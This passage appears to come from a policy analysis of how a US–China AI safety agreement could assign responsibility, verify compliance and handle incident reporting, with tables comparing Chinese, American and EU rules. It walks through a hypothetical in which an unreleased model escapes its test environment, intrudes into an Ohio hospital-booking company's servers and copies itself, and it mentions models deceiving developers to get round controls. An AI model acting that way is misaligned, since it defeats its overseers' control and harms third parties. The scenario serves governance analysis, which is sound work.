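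Foreign governments might also worry that endorsing primary-entity responsibility would mean endorsing the censorship that Chinese platforms carry out under that principle, and the over-removal that Kong Xiangwen criticises. Drafters can avoid most of this concern by listing the dangers the agreement covers, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with a pathogen, and leaving out general phrases like "social stability".

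Vague duties are also hard for another country to verify. When the Cyberspace Administration tells a company to "implement" its responsibility, the company can ask what the official wants. An American negotiator cannot, and has no way to tell whether a private meeting with executives led to better testing. China would reply that due diligence is vague too, and ITLOS did admit that its content is hard to describe precisely. But a state usually has to show its diligence with laws, inspections and penalties, and a private order is poor evidence. TC260 could fix much of this with a mandatory standard on what frontier developers must test and record.

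Enforcement by campaign has the same weakness. International law requires states to exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules, in the words of an International Court of Justice passage that ITLOS quotes. A three-month campaign against unsafe models would look impressive, but a developer that trained its most dangerous model a few months later might face no scrutiny. China's nuclear inspectors show that the state can supervise steadily when it chooses to, but they have far fewer sites to monitor than AI regulators would, and each plant takes years to build.

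China also has few independent auditors for frontier models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI to write a framework for testing extreme risks, trains models itself. A first agreement might work with less specialised auditors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that auditors can check whether a company follows its procedures for assessing risks and handling emergencies, much as the nuclear agency reviews documents during site visits. They could confirm that a test took place, but not that it revealed everything the model could do.

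Secrecy law may block some disclosure, especially if a laboratory works with the military. Article 27 of the nuclear convention lets each state protect national security and commercial information under its own law, and states joined partly for that reason. An AI agreement would probably need the same exception, so each government would know less about the other's most dangerous projects than about products such as chatbots.

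### The same test for the United States

California does better than China on the first premise because SB 53 names large developers and covers the models they use internally. But a foreign government would be relying on a state statute that Congress may override. If Washington promised that American developers would assess catastrophic risks, and SB 53 was the only law requiring them to, a federal freeze on state AI laws could leave it without a law to enforce that promise.

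A treaty that two thirds of the Senate approved would override conflicting state law. A president could instead sign an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor could abandon it just as easily. Asia Society notes that the channel American and Chinese officials opened in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the change of administration.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a duty to test because they usually begin after someone has been hurt. However, ITLOS included access to compensation among the sponsoring state's direct obligations, so a country whose courts hear victims' claims has met part of the international standard. China still could not reasonably treat the chance that a Californian jury might punish a developer as assurance that the developer had tested its model.

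The US government bodies that test frontier models have experience but little authority over releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024, but it doesn't license them either.

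The American government can still act fast when it finds a legal basis. Asia Society describes an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of concern that hostile users could bypass its safeguards. The order was as abrupt as the actions of Chinese regulators. Beijing might also doubt the motives behind such an order, because the United States can use export controls for both safety and competition.

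Neither the United States nor China clearly meets the nuclear convention's requirement that the regulator be separate from the bodies that promote the industry. CAISI's parent department also promotes American business. China's industry ministry is responsible for building up the AI sector, and its research academy runs the AI Industry Alliance.

### One obligation from start to finish: reporting an incident

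The first obligation would most likely be to warn the other side about a serious incident, because the two governments have already agreed to create a channel for such warnings. Xi Jinping also called for "early warning and emergency response systems" in a July 2026 speech, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased coding model. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, the model escapes its test environment, enters the servers of an Ohio company that runs booking software for hospitals, and copies itself there. An engineer in Hangzhou notices the traffic six hours later.

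The laboratory found out because it kept logs and someone was working that weekend to read them. Otherwise, the first warning would have come from Ohio. The Cybersecurity Law requires network logs, but no Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to monitor what an unreleased model does.

**The report to the regulator.** China's incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They mostly give detail to duties that existing statutes already imposed, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains. The Cyberspace Administration's own summary sorts incidents into four grades, and the deadlines depend on who runs the network:

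| Who runs the network | First report | Report to the national regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the supervising department and the police | Within half an hour for the two highest grades |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Within 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour for the two highest grades |
| Everyone else | Within 4 hours, to the provincial regulator | Within 1 hour for the two highest grades |

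The laboratory would normally fall into the last row. It would have to report by 1 p.m., and Beijing would know by 2 p.m. if the incident was grave enough. The laboratory can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. It must then submit a full analysis of causes, damage and lessons within 30 days of resolving the incident. Regulators punish late or false reports more heavily if they lead to serious harm, and may spare a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. This is a sensible incentive, because a company that expects a fine either way has little reason to report.

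The laboratory may conclude, however, that it has nothing to report. The measures cover events that damage networks, information systems or data and harm the state, society or the economy. Companies must report only events of the third grade ("relatively major") or above, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis's *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). On Saturday morning, the damaged servers are in Ohio and nothing in Hangzhou is broken. A cautious lawyer would report anyway, because a software fault can count as a cause, but another could argue that a model's escape does not fit any grade until it causes measurable damage. If the project involved state secrets, the laboratory would follow separate rules.

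The American rules are slower and have a similar gap. A laboratory in California would normally have 15 days to report an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that most triggers in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, even stolen weights count only if someone is hurt or property is damaged. The exception they identify is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. So the Californian company would have had to report the escape if the model had hidden its traffic, but perhaps not if it had escaped openly. The report would go to a Californian office, which may pass it to the federal government but need not.

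**The decision to alert.** In a nuclear accident, a Chinese national committee coordinates notification abroad under Article 60 of the Nuclear Safety Law. Nobody has published an equivalent for AI. The Cyberspace Administration would have the incident report, but Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the September talks with Washington and the foreign ministry handles diplomacy. Each has a reason to wait, because sending the alert would mean admitting that a Chinese model broke into an American company serving hospitals, and Washington might mistake the accident for an attack.

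A list of events that governments must always report would reduce this temptation. The World Health Organization's rules require states to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to three AI events: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They also tested their full set of criteria on ten real or constructed incidents. Five led to international escalation, two to a lesser alert, and three, including an alleged ricin plot, to no response. The people who designed the criteria ran the test themselves, so it is weak evidence of how officials would apply them quickly and with incomplete information. Under the list, though, the Hangzhou incident would automatically qualify as a loss of control, regardless of the damage in Ohio.

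Washington could verify part of the story itself from the Ohio company's logs. It could not check whether the laboratory had deleted other copies, or whether the model had really acted alone, because that evidence is in Hangzhou. China's 30-day analysis would contain much of what the Americans want to know, so an agreement could require each side to share a summary of such analyses. The recipient would still have to trust the side that wrote the summary. The European Commission could examine such a model within the EU, but the Commission is not part of the US–China channel.

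| Step | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Weak: no clear duty to watch an unreleased model | Better in California, where developers must assess internal use | Good for models above the threshold |
| Report | Very fast, but the grades measure damage to networks and data | Slow, mostly tied to harm, and addressed to a state | 2 to 15 days, mostly tied to harm |
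| Decision to alert | Short chain of command, but no published decision-maker | Federal government decides, perhaps without the report | Outside the US–China channel |
| Verification | Strong powers at home, little access for outsiders | Depends on companies' consent or a later lawsuit | Commission can demand documents and examine models |

Other countries would have more to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 confirmed absences of such provisions. Britain had 44 provisions on AI governance, but only two covered incident reporting. A worldwide duty to notify would have little effect in a country where no company has to report incidents to its own government.

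### Three ways to draft the duty

A **duty of result** would require each state to guarantee that no model developed on its territory causes a catastrophe abroad. This duty is simple, and a breach would be obvious, but only after the disaster. Governments are also unlikely to accept liability for everything their companies do, and ITLOS thought it unreasonable to make a state liable for each private violation. Duties of result make more sense for small, checkable acts, such as sending an alert within 24 hours of learning of an event.

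A duty of process would require each state to make its developers test models, secure the weights, keep records and report incidents. A clause modelled on Article 9 of the nuclear convention might require each party to ensure that the organisation training a frontier model has prime responsibility for its safety from the start of training. This is the closest match to primary-entity responsibility, which is also best read as a duty of conduct. If the Chinese text used *zeren* alone, a company could later dispute whether it had accepted a duty to take precautions or an obligation to compensate victims. Drafters could avoid this by using 义务 (*yiwu*, "duty") for precautions and 赔偿责任 (*peichang zeren*, "liability to compensate") for compensation.

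A developer can meet a process duty by running a weak test and filing a report, if inspectors check only that the report exists. The agreement would therefore need to name the model abilities that developers must test for, and let outside experts repeat some of the tests.

The most far-reaching option would be **mutual recognition**, with each government accepting the other's test results. A Chinese developer could then test its model in Shanghai and enter the American market without a second test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on international recognition of certificates. Mutual recognition between China and the United States would be premature, because each side would need to know what the other had measured. The Chinese tests centre on unlawful content, and the American government's new benchmark for cyberattack skills is classified.

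Open weights would make a first trial easier for American testers, who can download a published Chinese model and repeat the company's safety tests without permission. Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models, which their developers keep closed. To practise on equal terms, the two governments could both test the same published models, one American and one Chinese, and compare results before either had to rely on the other's claims about a closed model.
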